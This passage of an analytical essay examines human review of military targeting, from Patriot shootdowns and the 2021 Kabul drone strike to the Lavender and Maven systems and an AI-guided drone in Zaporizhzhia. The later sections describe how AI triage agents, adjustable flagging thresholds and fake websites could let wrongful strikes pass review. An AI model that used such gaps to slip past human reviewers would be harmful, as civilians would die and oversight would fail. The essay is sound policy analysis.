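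The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, so its crew could not easily compare what they saw with what others saw. They had trained to recognise general types of threat but not false alarms.

On April 2, Patriot crews saw a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the first shootdown, the army had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that an officer told a battery to make its launchers ready. She expected to decide separately whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

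The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software and that their procedures were largely automatic. It also counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If the software mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, crews would see about 41 false missiles and nine real ones. Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare.

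But ignoring alarms would also be dangerous. In February 1991, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software of a Patriot missile defense system had made its radar search the wrong part of the sky, so the system never engaged the missile. The crew could not catch this failure because their screens did not show an incoming missile.

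### Whether human judgement should be the standard

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the case for human control rests on an idealised human. Critics, he says, compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls their anger. Real soldiers suffer from cognitive biases, exhaustion and fear, especially in combat. Compassion sometimes restrains them, but he thinks stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good. He expects better sensors and AI to make autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than people ever have. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which emphasises checking whether a weapon can comply before anyone uses it.

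The Vincennes case supports his view of soldiers, since the machine had the right data and people misread it. But the crew started the attack, which a person with only a veto can't do. If the Vincennes had been able to fire only when both the crew and the recorded data indicated a hostile aircraft, Flight 655 would probably not have been shot down. The same rule would also prevent a crew from defending itself when the machine misses a real attack, as happened at Dhahran.

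Heller is therefore right that human judgement is a poor standard for deciding whether a machine is good enough. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than an exhausted crew could save civilians even if it is far from perfect. But a person and a machine can also work together and check each other, as long as the person does not simply rely on the machine's label.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes the kind of fallible soldier Heller has in mind. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision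 and the responsibility were his own.

He still thinks people should make lethal decisions in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers can infer intentions from context in a way AI can't. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean. He also thinks AI could have helped him in 2009 by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

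His own mistake is weak evidence for keeping the decision with people, because he was an experienced leader with good support. It better supports checking what each report establishes. The intercepts led everyone to expect the enemy. The snipers and machine-gunners confirmed that somebody was moving, but not who it was, so the three reports seemed to agree even though they established different things. A reliable display of every Ranger's position might have helped more than a wiser leader or a machine that could read intentions.

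Fatigue may have made the reports harder to question. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that tired people became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve alert people's performance, but detection with the cues did not get worse with fatigue. This supports part of Heller's argument, because it suggests a limited role for machines in continuing to look when people are too exhausted to do so.

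### What training, displays and separate evidence can change

Training works best when it shows people how the machine fails. In Skitka's crew experiment, telling people to verify had little effect, but explaining the errors they were likely to make reduced one type by about a third. Patriot crews could have practised with false missiles as well as real threats. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners attentive and shows how often they miss one. If armed forces test their reviewers with flawed target files, they could include wrongly labelled drone video. Reviewers should also practise identifying vehicles without software, because people who can't identify a vehicle themselves have little basis for disagreeing with the software.

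Displays can make a contradiction easier to notice. If an arrow had shown that Flight 655 was climbing, the crew would not have had to compare altitude readings during a battle. Targeting software could show the evidence against a target, such as a farm track beside the supposed launcher, next to the evidence for it.

The order of information matters too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty. Those who saw the AI's wrong assessment before judging were less accurate than those who had to judge first. The drone's operator could also watch the unlabelled video and record what is in it before the software adds its box. This might reduce omissions too, since the operator would not yet have been told where to look, but it would be safer to give a second person the sole task of looking for civilians.

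None of this helps if the video is misleading. A second program trained on the same images may mistake the same lorry for a launcher, so the operator needs a separate source, such as someone on the ground who knows the farm. People with separate evidence also need a clear opportunity to use it. If the captain of the Vincennes had been required to ask the captains of nearby ships whether they agreed, Carlson could have answered without interrupting him in the middle of a battle. There was probably time for that question in 1988, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide and half its radios missing could not have waited long for a reply.

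## Attacks that several layers approved: Kabul 2021, Gaza and Minab

People who have more time to question an attack can still miss the question that matters. Civilians died in Kabul in 2021, in Gaza from 2023 and in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, even though people were in the loop. None of these cases involved a weapon proven to be fully autonomous. In Kabul and Minab, people chose the targets of guided missiles, and in Gaza the dispute is about a decision-support system. But an autonomous weapon would depend on the same kinds of analysts, databases and commanders before launch.

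### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On August 26, 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Over the next three days, American forces received intelligence that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would attack again, and several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later described the day of the American strike hour by hour in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021).

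As many as six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a.m. on August 29, a white Corolla stopped there and its occupants collected a bag. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for a California-based aid group, who spent the day fetching a laptop, driving colleagues around and filling water canisters to take home. The drones followed him for eight hours. At 4:53 p.m., a Hellfire missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, killing three men and seven children.

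*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of the military's first investigation, obtained by The New York Times, to describe how ordinary errands were mistaken for a plot. Analysts decided that a package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully the men handled it. They took Ahmadi's winding route as an attempt to avoid cameras. When somebody shut the gate behind the car, an official took that person for another plotter. Around the time men were unloading jugs from the boot, a report arrived that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul, which seemed to match the scene.

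A hypothetical example shows how quickly such signs add up. Suppose the chance that this Corolla belonged to the plotters was 1% at first, and analysts treated each of four signs as five times more likely for a bomber than for an ordinary driver. Together, the four signs would raise the chance to 86%. But ordinary drivers in Kabul also carry bags, load jugs and make a lot of stops. If they show these signs as often as bombers do, the chance is still 1% after all four. Anyone further up the chain who accepts the analysts' reading of the signs will also accept the 86%.

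The official review, led by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no breach of the law of war. Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, according to an Axios report excerpted in Hot Air's *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as calling what happened "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". Another person reviewing the same video and reports would probably have reached the same conclusion as those involved.

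Some evidence that could have changed their minds never reached them. Commanders did not know that one of the suspicious buildings was the aid group's office, according to The New Zealand Herald. A child was visible in the drone video two minutes before launch, but nobody watching noticed. The CIA was following the car with its own drone and warned that civilians, possibly including children, were there. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the warning came after the military had fired. The CIA analysts were not with the strike team, and it is unclear whether anyone had told them that a launch was imminent.

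One piece of contrary evidence apparently arrived in time. A witness in the military's investigation said new intelligence indicated that the airport attack had been postponed until the next day. That was a reason to keep watching the car, but the team feared losing it.

McKenzie denied that the strike was rushed, while Said stressed that the team had only hours to analyse what his investigators studied for weeks. Both had a point. Analysts normally spend days or longer learning a suspect's habits before a strike of this kind, but eight hours was long enough to find out who occupied an office building, and the team spent much of that time collecting more signs that it then misread. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* explains that the rules for self-defence also reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target and the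 absence of civilians, a lower bar than the "near certainty" that governed many other drone strikes.

The team was right that an attack was coming. Rockets hit the airport area the next day, and Times journalists traced them to a different white Toyota, about 200 metres from where the surveillance had begun. Anyone who believed the file would therefore have thought it dangerous to veto the strike. The team needed somebody with other information, such as a list of aid offices, or with a direct line to the CIA analysts. Just Security points out that American forces had a similar problem in Afghanistan six years earlier, when an aircrew without a properly working no-strike list attacked a hospital and killed more than forty people.

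Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations and a review of how teams check for civilians. In December 2021 the defense secretary accepted a recommendation to penalise nobody, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Shared failures are hard to punish because each person's conclusion can look reasonable given what the others had told them.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

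The central facts about Gaza are disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. It describes an AI system that scored people in Gaza by how much they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the army when a marked person entered the family home, so that aircraft could bomb the home at night.

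Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them or finding out why the software had picked a name. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were listed by mistake, though nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

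According to Abraham, several older checks disappeared or shrank:

- Before the war, the army reserved the category of people it could bomb at home for senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one, establish where he lived and confirm that he was there. After October 7, 2023, the category covered every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank.
- The army stopped requiring an individual review of each name after intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found Lavender about 90% accurate.
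- Software estimated how many civilians were in a house, often without anyone checking the house itself.
- For junior militants, the army dropped the assessment after a strike that would have shown whom the bomb had killed.

Losing the last of these does harm over a longer period, because an army that doesn't learn whom it killed can't tell whether the 10% figure is still accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

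Checking that a target is male catches almost none of the errors that matter most. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people with the same name as a militant. Most of these people are men, so they would pass the check. In the shared-failure formula, nearly every mistaken entry for a man belongs to s, the share of errors that cannot be reduced by adding reviewers who make the same check.

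The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the computer's output is advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

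Both sides therefore agree that the military uses software to help find targets and that a person approves the attacks. The claims about the 20 seconds, the error rate and the permission to adopt whole lists come from six unnamed people in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. The Guardian also reported them, but relied on the same six people. The sources had inside knowledge and described their own part in the killing, which makes their accounts more credible. But they may have worked only in certain units or during certain weeks, and outsiders can't inspect the software or the approval records.

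If the testimony is accurate, it also helps to explain why Israeli personnel seemed more sceptical of AI in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment. Participants in the experiment could act on their doubts, whereas an officer whose superiors have already accepted the list has little reason to voice them. The bombing can therefore go ahead even if nobody involved has automation bias.

### The school in the military database

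On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that the local prosecutor's final count in April was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian officials had earlier given figures between 168 and 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

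The missiles seem to have hit what planners aimed at. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR (2026) that the damage showed "very precise targeting" of almost every building in the compound. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the American targeting database still listed the site as military.

Anyone who looked closely could have seen the change. Satellite images show new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls in 2018. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. An American intelligence analyst noticed the alterations in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

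Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described these failures to Bloomberg anonymously. They also said the White House had demanded an overwhelming opening attack on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. Target lists that used to take staff hours to prepare took minutes in the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data.

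After 2021, partly in response to the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams that map where civilians live and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth then cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and the officials don't know whether one would have caught the mistake. The Intercept (2026) reports that two days after the Minab strike, Hegseth told reporters that the campaign had "no stupid rules of engagement".

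Much of this could change when the Pentagon publishes its findings. The officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but in October advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said officially that the inquiry was still going on. In July, CNN had reported that the Pentagon was delaying a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, which would give the Pentagon a reason to avoid declaring it complete.

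In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by October.

### What AI did at Minab

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. The school's site was entered in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg thought that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or contradictory information, though nobody has explained why they expected that. Palantir says that it is not responsible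 for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who reject the idea that AI caused the attack. They are right about its origin, since the wrong label was years old and people had failed to correct it. But the two accounts are compatible, because an outdated entry does harm only when somebody acts on it, and staff who believe that software has checked for outdated entries are less likely to check themselves. Sagan's social shirking applies equally when people rely on a program instead of a colleague.

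It is not publicly known whether software or a person moved the school's site up the list. Maven has Anthropic's Claude built into it, according to Air Force Times, but nobody has shown that Claude handled this target. It is also unknown whether a slower process would have found the school, since the label had gone uncorrected for most of a decade without time pressure.

### Which premise failed

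| Premise | Kabul | Gaza, if the testimony is accurate | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Several people can each stop the attack | At least the ground commander could | Officers could reject a name, but did not have to examine it | Commanders could; the civilian-harm team took no part |
| 2. Their mistakes are largely independent | Failed: everyone followed one suspect car | Failed: everyone started from Lavender's list | Failed: everyone used one outdated entry |
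| 3. They are willing to refuse | Not tested | Unclear | Not tested, as far as is known |
| 4. They have time and information | Some time, poor information | Very little of either | Little time, outdated information |

Independence (premise 2) failed in all three places, but for different reasons that call for different remedies. In Kabul, separate information was arriving continually, so better communication might have saved the family. In Minab, it had been stored for seven years in a computer that the targeting staff did not use. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, the army decided that it could do without separate information, so the failure was a policy that a general could have reversed quickly.

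A lack of courage to object played little part in the Kabul attack, and nothing so far suggests that it played any in Minab. Nobody is known to have believed that either attack was wrong and kept quiet. Even an officer in the strike cell who was as willing to refuse as Vasili Arkhipov was in 1962 would have needed a reason, and the file contained none. In Gaza, some of the officers who later spoke to reporters clearly had misgivings, but it isn't clear what would have happened to one who insisted on spending an hour checking each name.

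People study these three cases because the layers failed, so they are as biased a sample as the nuclear near-misses, but in the opposite direction. When an analyst notices a playground and removes a site from the list, there is no strike for journalists to investigate. Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate how often reviewers succeed, but they show that a long chain of review can fail completely even when the people in it are honest and well trained.

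### A thousand targets a day

The reported peak in Iran was 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds. One person could not review targets carefully at that rate, but a team working in parallel could. If each target gets 20 minutes, 1,000 targets take about 333 working hours, which 42 people could cover in eight-hour shifts.

| Time per target | Working hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed for one layer |
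|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |

Three separate layers of review, at 20 minutes per target each, would need 125 people a day. That is a lot of trained analysts and lawyers, but few compared with the tens of thousands of troops in Central Command's war. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, the 42 reviewers needed for one layer would cost $8.4 million, about the price of four Tomahawks. How carefully an army reviews targets at this volume therefore depends on staffing and priorities as well as speed.

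By the same arithmetic, the ten people on the civilian-harm team before the cuts could have spent almost five minutes on each of 1,000 targets in one shift. The one who remained could have spent 29 seconds on each, not much longer than the reported check in Gaza.

Schools and naval bases don't move, so some of the work could have been done before the day of the strikes. The old team of ten could have spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 fixed targets in a little over four days, while the one remaining person would have needed more than eight weeks. The case for Gaza is similar but less clear-cut, because people move. Reviewing all 37,000 names for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, which 42 reviewers could finish in 37 days. Each strike might then need a quick final check of who is in the house.

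There are good objections to this. Skilled analysts are scarce, and a government that decides to go to war can't train 42 of them in two days. Someone who reviews 24 files in a shift may examine the last few badly. Reviewing an outdated file for 20 minutes is no better than reviewing it for 20 seconds, and the Kabul team made its mistake despite having eight hours. More time helps only if reviewers use it to check something the planners have not already looked at, such as a recent satellite photograph or the website of the building next door.

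Armies could also save review time by spending most of it on the riskiest attacks. If 100 of the 1,000 targets are close to civilians and get an hour each, while the other 900 get five minutes each, the total is 175 hours, or 22 reviewers. But somebody has to sort the targets first. At Minab, sorting by the label in the database would probably have put the school with the ordinary military buildings.

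### When software chooses what reviewers see

Commanders short of reviewers will want AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to sort target files. An agent could read every file, compare it with other sources and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Palantir took a step in this direction after the Minab strike by adding functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had caught some anomalies.

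Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. An agent sends 100 of the targets to human reviewers, including 15 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers catch 90% of those 15. On average, 6.5 wrongful attacks go ahead, including 1.5 that the reviewers miss and five that the agent didn't send them. Better reviewers could not bring the number below five, because they never see the targets the agent misses.

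The agent may still be worth using. Five reviewers on one shift could spend 24 minutes on each of the 100 selected files, but less than two and a half minutes on each of the full 1,000. If they caught only 30% of mistakes at that speed, 14 wrongful attacks would go ahead. If 42 reviewers looked at every file and caught 80% of mistakes, four would go ahead. The agent is much better than five hurried reviewers and, with these numbers, somewhat worse than a full staff of 42. A government could also use the agent alongside a full staff.

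The agent's sources of information matter more than its reasoning ability. Checking the targeting database for contradictions will not reveal an entry that is consistently out of date. An agent that searched public maps, recent images and local websites could have found the school in Minab within minutes, and it could check every target just as thoroughly. An enemy could exploit this by creating a website for a fake school inside a missile base, so the agent should refer such cases to a person rather than cancel the attack itself.

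Agents also write summaries, and a reviewer with 20 minutes will often read little else. If the summary leaves out a remark like the one the analyst made in 2019, the lawyer, the targeting officer and the commander will all miss it. Reviewers can also make omission errors when a warning is missing, as may have happened at Central Command. If software starts the attacks, as foreseen in the 2026 targeting doctrine, an attack on a target that the agent does not flag could go ahead by default.

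A commander who controls the agent and wants fewer refusals could also avoid vetoes without overruling the lawyers, by raising the threshold for sending them a file. An office that does not answer to that commander should therefore set the threshold, and reviewers should be able to open any file, including those the agent has passed. They could start each shift with a few files chosen at random. However, if five of the 900 targets that the agent let through were wrong, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of the five only about a quarter of the time. Flawed test files, like those for human reviewers, would expose the agent's misses faster.

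## Whether combat leaves time for several human checks

Checking a target takes time, whether people or software do it. The most common military objection to several human checks is that combat does not allow that time. The objection holds when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, but it is much weaker for most planned attacks on people.

### Deciding faster than the enemy

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and military theorist, described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what its observations mean), decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before the other can respond, so the slower side keeps reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

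Suppose an enemy air-defence vehicle is driving at 50 km/h, and three reviewers approve an attack on it one after another, taking 20 seconds each. By the time the third approves, the vehicle is more than 800 metres from where the first reviewer saw it. If its crew lets software handle each engagement from start to finish in ten seconds, the vehicle could have fired at six aircraft in that minute.

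As US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if rivals' "Terminators" could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad", as quoted in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Boyd's theory suggests that deciding faster doesn't always help. He thought orientation was the most important step, because a side that misunderstands the situation will only act on its mistake sooner if it speeds up. For example, a machine that fires at decoys within two seconds runs out of ammunition faster than a person would. But a good decision can come too late, so a quick, crude one is sometimes better.

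### Twenty-nine seconds

When a missile flies towards a warship three metres above the sea, the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar 20 metres up until it is about 25 km away. Suppose three reviewers each need 20 seconds to judge whether the ship should fire at the missile.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 25 km | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Time left after three reviewers in turn | 23 seconds | None; they finish 31 seconds too late |
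| Time left after three reviewers at once | 63 seconds | 9 seconds |

If the reviewers work in turn, the faster missile hits the ship while the second reviewer is still deciding. If they work at the same time, the ship has nine seconds left, perhaps enough for one shot. Navies can also gain time by detecting missiles farther away. A radar aircraft that detected the faster missile at 100 km would give the ship 118 seconds, enough for all three reviewers in turn.

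A ship's last line of defence has much less time. If a gun can reliably hit missiles only within 2 km, it has 2.4 seconds to stop the faster missile. Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy pilot, writes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. The missile travels 425 metres in that half-second, which doesn't include any time to decide whether to fire.

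Navies therefore make most of the decision in advance. The Phalanx gun automatically assesses whether it has destroyed a missile, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), but the crew decides when to put it in automatic mode and can order it to stop. On ships with the Aegis combat system, as Scharre explains in *Army of None*, the crew writes rules about the speed, height and direction of what the ship may attack. In most modes a person must still approve each launch, but in the most automatic mode the ship fires at anything that fits the rules unless somebody intervenes. The crew can also block all launches with a switch.

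In 2015, at least 30 countries had defences with supervised automatic modes, according to *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, by Scharre and Michael Horowitz in Defense One. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Red Cross and the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, found that people strictly limit what such weapons may attack, where and for how long. Forces also warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio to stay out of the area.

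Several people can check these rules without time pressure. For example, a ship that fired automatically only at objects faster than 500 metres per second would spare every airliner, because airliners fly slower than 300 metres per second. This assumes that the ship measures speed correctly. A person would have to approve attacks on slower objects, which leave more time for a decision. The rule would protect friendly fighter jets less, since they can fly faster than the limit.

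### Why one supervisor is not enough

Once the weapon is in automatic mode, the supervisor may have only a few seconds to veto an attack, possibly after waiting all day. Boulanin and colleagues quote a Patriot commander who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor who has not been following events needs time to understand them before deciding, which could take the whole minute.

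Research on unarmed robots suggests a larger team. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

One drone with one payload, such as a camera or a weapon, would need three people: one for the drone, one for the payload, and a safety officer. Forty such drones would need 81 people, because they would share one safety officer. Errors go unnoticed when there are too few people, but having too many makes coordination worse.

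The formula supports involving several people, but not having them approve an attack one after another. One person can watch the target, another the surroundings and a third the machine, all at the same time. If each has a stop button, three people need no more time than one, though that can still be too slow when a missile is two seconds away.

### When the operator's link fails

Even with plenty of time, an operator may be unable to abort an attack if the enemy jams the radio signal or the weapon is underwater, where radio works badly. The United States is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, gives this as a reason for needing autonomous weapons.

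If a drone always turns back when it loses its link to the operator, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer, including attacks that all the reviewers approved. A drone that always carries on avoids this, but the operator loses the veto where the enemy is most active.

This conflict can be reduced, because a weapon can resist jamming without being autonomous. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Others finish the attack without a link after a person has chosen the target. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that guide themselves to an incoming drone once an operator has selected it and ordered the attack, according to Outlook India (2026).

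This works best if the target is visible before the link fails. The operator of the drone over the wooded valley can't select a rocket launcher that is still under the trees. If the enemy jams the whole valley, somebody has to decide before launch whether the drone may select a launcher on its own.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian commanders and drone experts concluded that software had been guiding the drone and selecting its exact target, according to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a New York Times report.

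The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that looks like a toy plane. It came in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). In wreckage from this and other attacks on the city, investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera images to stay on course, and code that showed what types of object, such as propane tanks, its makers had trained it to recognise and attack.

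The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone can follow a programmed route without selecting a target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes this point and treats the code as better evidence. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. But the published report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, outsiders can't inspect the code, and Russia has not publicly confirmed the account. So the evidence that Russia is testing such drones is stronger than the evidence about what this drone was aiming at when it hit the wall.

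If the investigators are right, people made most of the important choices. They sent an explosive drone into a city, picked a particular gas station, trained the software to look for certain objects and included no way to recall the drone. The software kept the drone on course and, near the gas station, selected a target, most likely a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building, so nobody seems to have chosen the wall it hit.

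Under the US directive, whether the drone was fully autonomous, as news reports called it, depends on what its operators knew. Weapons that choose among targets in a group are not new. Another paper from CNAS (2021) describes missiles that release smaller munitions over a group of targets selected by people, and each munition then picks one. The drone might count as semi-autonomous if the Russian operators had identified the tanks at this gas station as their target, but it was autonomous if they sent it there to attack whatever it recognised.

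The target was a gas station, which does not move, so the planners had time for many reviews. Local officials said Russia had been targeting gas stations and recruitment centres to test the drones, and Ukraine says the tests in the city began in May.

An operator with live video might have seen the people or steered round the building, but that would have helped only if the operator wanted to spare them. In 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on their screens. Those operators' commanders could also have staffed every layer of review with people who shared their aims.

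### Who created the hurry

Defenders of human control often exclude missile defence from their proposals. Jones (2020) does so in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. Jones responds to the objection that combat is too fast for human control by arguing that missile defences attack objects rather than people, so a rule requiring human control need not cover them. This answers most of the objection, but some objects, such as tanks and aircraft, have people inside. The victims of the Patriot shootdowns died because a missile defence mistook their aircraft for missiles. A better exemption would cover only weapons that attack uncrewed projectiles in areas that civilians have been told to avoid.

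Attacks on buildings and other fixed targets are at the other extreme. Cummings writes that teams of analysts and weapons specialists normally plan such attacks days or weeks ahead. That is ample time for three reviewers, although time does not guarantee a good review. In 1999, planners with faulty maps mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The review failed to catch the error, and an American aircraft bombed the embassy, killing three journalists.

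Many attacks fall between these extremes. Suppose a launcher fires rockets at a town and needs five minutes to pack up and leave. Three reviewers working in turn for 20 seconds each would leave four minutes. If they worked at the same time, each could spend three minutes looking for civilians. Soldiers under direct fire may have only seconds, but they are usually there in person and can judge whether to shoot back.

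Sometimes the people who say they lack time for checks caused the shortage themselves. The planners of the opening attack on Iran chose the day and the number of targets. In 2019 the US Army wanted software that would let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than the manual process, according to Army Technology. If the manual process takes 30 seconds, the software would save at least 20, which is the time one reviewer needs in the missile example. A commander could use that time for the review or to fire sooner.

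When an enemy tank is about to shoot, the urgency is real and firing sooner makes sense. A commander targeting a parked lorry can wait the extra 20 seconds. A government could write this distinction into its rules by asking planners to state what the force would lose by waiting five minutes. If the risk is only that the target might drive away, and the drone could follow it, the reviewers can use the five minutes for their checks.

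### Flash war

Speed can also endanger the side that has it. On May 6, 2010, an automated sale of shares interacted with fast trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost almost a tenth of its value in minutes. Scharre and Horowitz warned that autonomous weapons could interact in a similar way and start a "flash war", in which fighting escalates before people can intervene.

This could happen even if every weapon works as intended. Suppose two countries' armed drones patrol opposite sides of a border, and a faulty sensor causes one drone to fire a single shot. Each country has programmed its drones to answer every attack with two attacks, and each answer takes two seconds.

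After 20 seconds and ten rounds of retaliation, the latest round contains 2^10, or 1,024, attacks. If a person had to spend 20 seconds approving each counterattack, there would have been only two attacks by then. Real forces would run out of drones, and their programming would be more complicated, but the example shows why neither government could discover the danger by testing only its own drones. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that no one can model in advance how opposing countries' systems will interact.

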